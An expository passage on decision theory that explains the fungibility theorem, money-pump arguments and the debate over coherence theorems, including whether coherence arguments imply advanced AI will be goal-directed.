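Harsanyi's Pareto condition has the same role for people as Fishburn's condition has for attributes. In one coin toss, Alice and Bob either both win or both lose. In another, exactly one of them wins. Each person has the same chance of winning in both tosses, so if each cares only about their own prize, both are indifferent between the tosses, and the group must be indifferent too. But this argument relies on respecting Alice's and Bob's preferences. Vanilla and chocolate have no preferences, so there is no similar reason to ignore whether someone gets them together.

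Harsanyi assumes that the group already has VNM preferences. *A fungibility theorem* restates a result by Stuart Armstrong that doesn't make this assumption. The theorem starts with a set of policies, which are plans for what to do in every situation, and several values, V₁ to Vₙ, such as a person's own welfare and their family's. Each value assigns a number to every policy. The theorem also assumes that the person can mix policies. For any two policies and any odds, some policy must score the average of the two, weighted by those odds, on every value.

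Call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every value and better on some. The theorem is that every such policy maximises

c₁V₁ + c₂V₂ + … + cₙVₙ

for some weights that are not negative and not all zero.

Suppose four policies score (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) and (6, 7) on a person's own welfare and their family's. The third is wasteful even without the fourth, because tossing a coin between the first two averages (5, 5). If we plot all the policies and their mixtures, they fill a shape with no dents. The fourth policy is at a corner of this shape, so we can draw a straight line that touches the corner and leaves everything else on one side. The slope of the line gives the weights. Equal weights work here, because they give the fourth policy a total of 13 and the first two 10 each. So do any weights that count the person's own welfare between 0.5 and 1.75 times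 as much as their family's.

These values apply to whole policies or whole histories of the world, so adding them implies nothing about whether utilities add across the items in a bundle. Suppose someone values both the taste of ice cream and their health. Vanilla, chocolate and both together score 6, 5 and 8 for taste, and −1, −1 and −2 for health. If the two values have equal weight, the totals are 5, 4 and 6. Each total is a sum of the two values, but the interaction term between the flavours is still 6 − 5 − 4 = −3.

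The theorem also doesn't show that every loop is a mistake. Suppose Fred cares only about taste and dollars, and is equally likely to face each pair of dishes. Pizza scores 0 for taste and costs $2, spaghetti scores 0.3 and costs $4, and saltimbocca scores 0.6 and costs $6. Fred's loop gives him an average taste of 0.3 for an average of $4. No other policy gives him more taste for the same money, because each extra dollar buys exactly 0.15 more taste. But if saltimbocca scored 0.9, the loop would give him an average taste of 0.4 for $4. He could get 0.45 for the same money by never choosing spaghetti and tossing a coin when offered pizza or saltimbocca.

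A reader of *A fungibility theorem* objected that an agent can always choose a Pareto optimal option without using the same weights each time. Suppose an agent always picks the option with the highest product of two values. If it can choose (10, 0), (0, 10) or any mixture of them, it picks (5, 5), which requires weighting the two values equally. If it can choose (10, 0), (0, 30) or any mixture of them, it picks (5, 15), which requires weighting the first value three times as heavily as the second.

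The post's defence is that the agent should judge its policy before it knows which choice it will face. If both choices are equally likely, the product rule gives an average of (5, 10). An agent that always gives the first value twice the weight of the second would pick (10, 0) from the first set and (0, 30) from the second, for an average of (5, 15). This agent does as well on the first value and better on the second.

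This shows why changing the weights can be wasteful. But the reader replied that the best weights depend on how likely the agent thinks each choice is. If the agent revises those probabilities, the Pareto condition doesn't determine whether it should keep the weights that suited its old beliefs or adopt new ones.

### Are there coherence theorems?

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents the pizza example as one of a large family of coherence theorems that point to the same core properties. In 2023 Elliott Thornley replied with *There are no coherence theorems*. He argued that no theorem shows that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies (strategies worse than some other available strategy), though writers on AI safety often cite theorems as showing this.

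The VNM theorem supports his point, because it leaves open what happens to an agent that violates the axioms. Money pump arguments are supposed to fill this gap, but they need further premises about foresight, plans and what a rational agent may care about.

One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the title was wrong, and that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of constructing Dutch books. Another thought his definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow. On a looser definition, such a theorem only has to show that an agent which avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour also has some kind of consistency. Part of this dispute is about words, since both sides can agree that the theorems have premises. The substantive disagreement is over whether those premises are good enough, and completeness is the hardest to defend.

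Suppose someone prefers a fresh apple to a slightly bruised one but can't compare either with an orange. They might swap the fresh apple for the orange and then the orange for the bruised apple. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls such a pump non-forcing, because each swap is rationally permitted but not required. The person can avoid the loss by planning to refuse the bruised apple and keeping to that plan unless they prefer to depart from it. Unlike a resolute person whose preferences form a loop, they never have to choose something they like less.

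Gustafsson constructs a more elaborate pump for incomplete preferences. He acknowledges that it would fail if rationality required people to keep to their plans in this way, but replies that if a person doesn't prefer keeping the plan, it is hard to see what would be irrational about departing from it. This shows only that departing is rationally permitted. An agent that happens to keep to its plans will never end up with the bruised apple, so its incomplete preferences need not leave it worse off.

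This matters for the rest of the theory because Gustafsson's argument for transitivity relies on completeness, and his argument for independence relies on both completeness and transitivity. For continuity, he finds only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". Someone who wouldn't accept any risk of death to get a second candy bar would pay a fixed sum to remove any such risk, however small. That may be extreme, but the person does get a slightly lower risk of death for the money.

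Even someone with perfectly consistent preferences can face a choice where every available strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy is better. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a trader who offers a person more money at every step of an endless series, but takes it all back and charges a fee if the person never stops. Wherever the person stops, they would have done better to stop one step later. Gustafsson therefore counts it as irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free, but not merely to miss a sure gain.

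There is also a dispute about what coherence would tell us about an agent's behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that coherence arguments don't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. One difficulty is that any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories, such as one that gives 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it does and 0 to all others. Even the ice cream eater who pays to go around the loop maximises such a function. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defended the weaker claim that coherence arguments imply some pressure towards goal-directedness. Some agents could still never become goal-directed, for instance because they never notice their losses or don't mind them.

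To rule out the trivial utility functions, we have to limit which differences between outcomes count. *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Vanilla after three swaps would then be the same outcome as vanilla after none. This gives coherence some content, but it requires us to judge which concerns are reasonable, and someone who enjoys trading might disagree.

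The case against loops is stronger than the case for all four axioms, because the Upfront Money Pump doesn't rely on completeness. Avoiding loops is also enough to rank a finite list of options. At least one option must have nothing preferred to it, because otherwise we could keep moving to a preferred option until we returned to an earlier one, which would be a loop. We can start the ranking with an option that has nothing preferred to it, remove it from the list and repeat. The resulting order is consistent with all of the agent's preferences, but it also ranks pairs that the agent can't compare, and it doesn't determine how far apart the options are.
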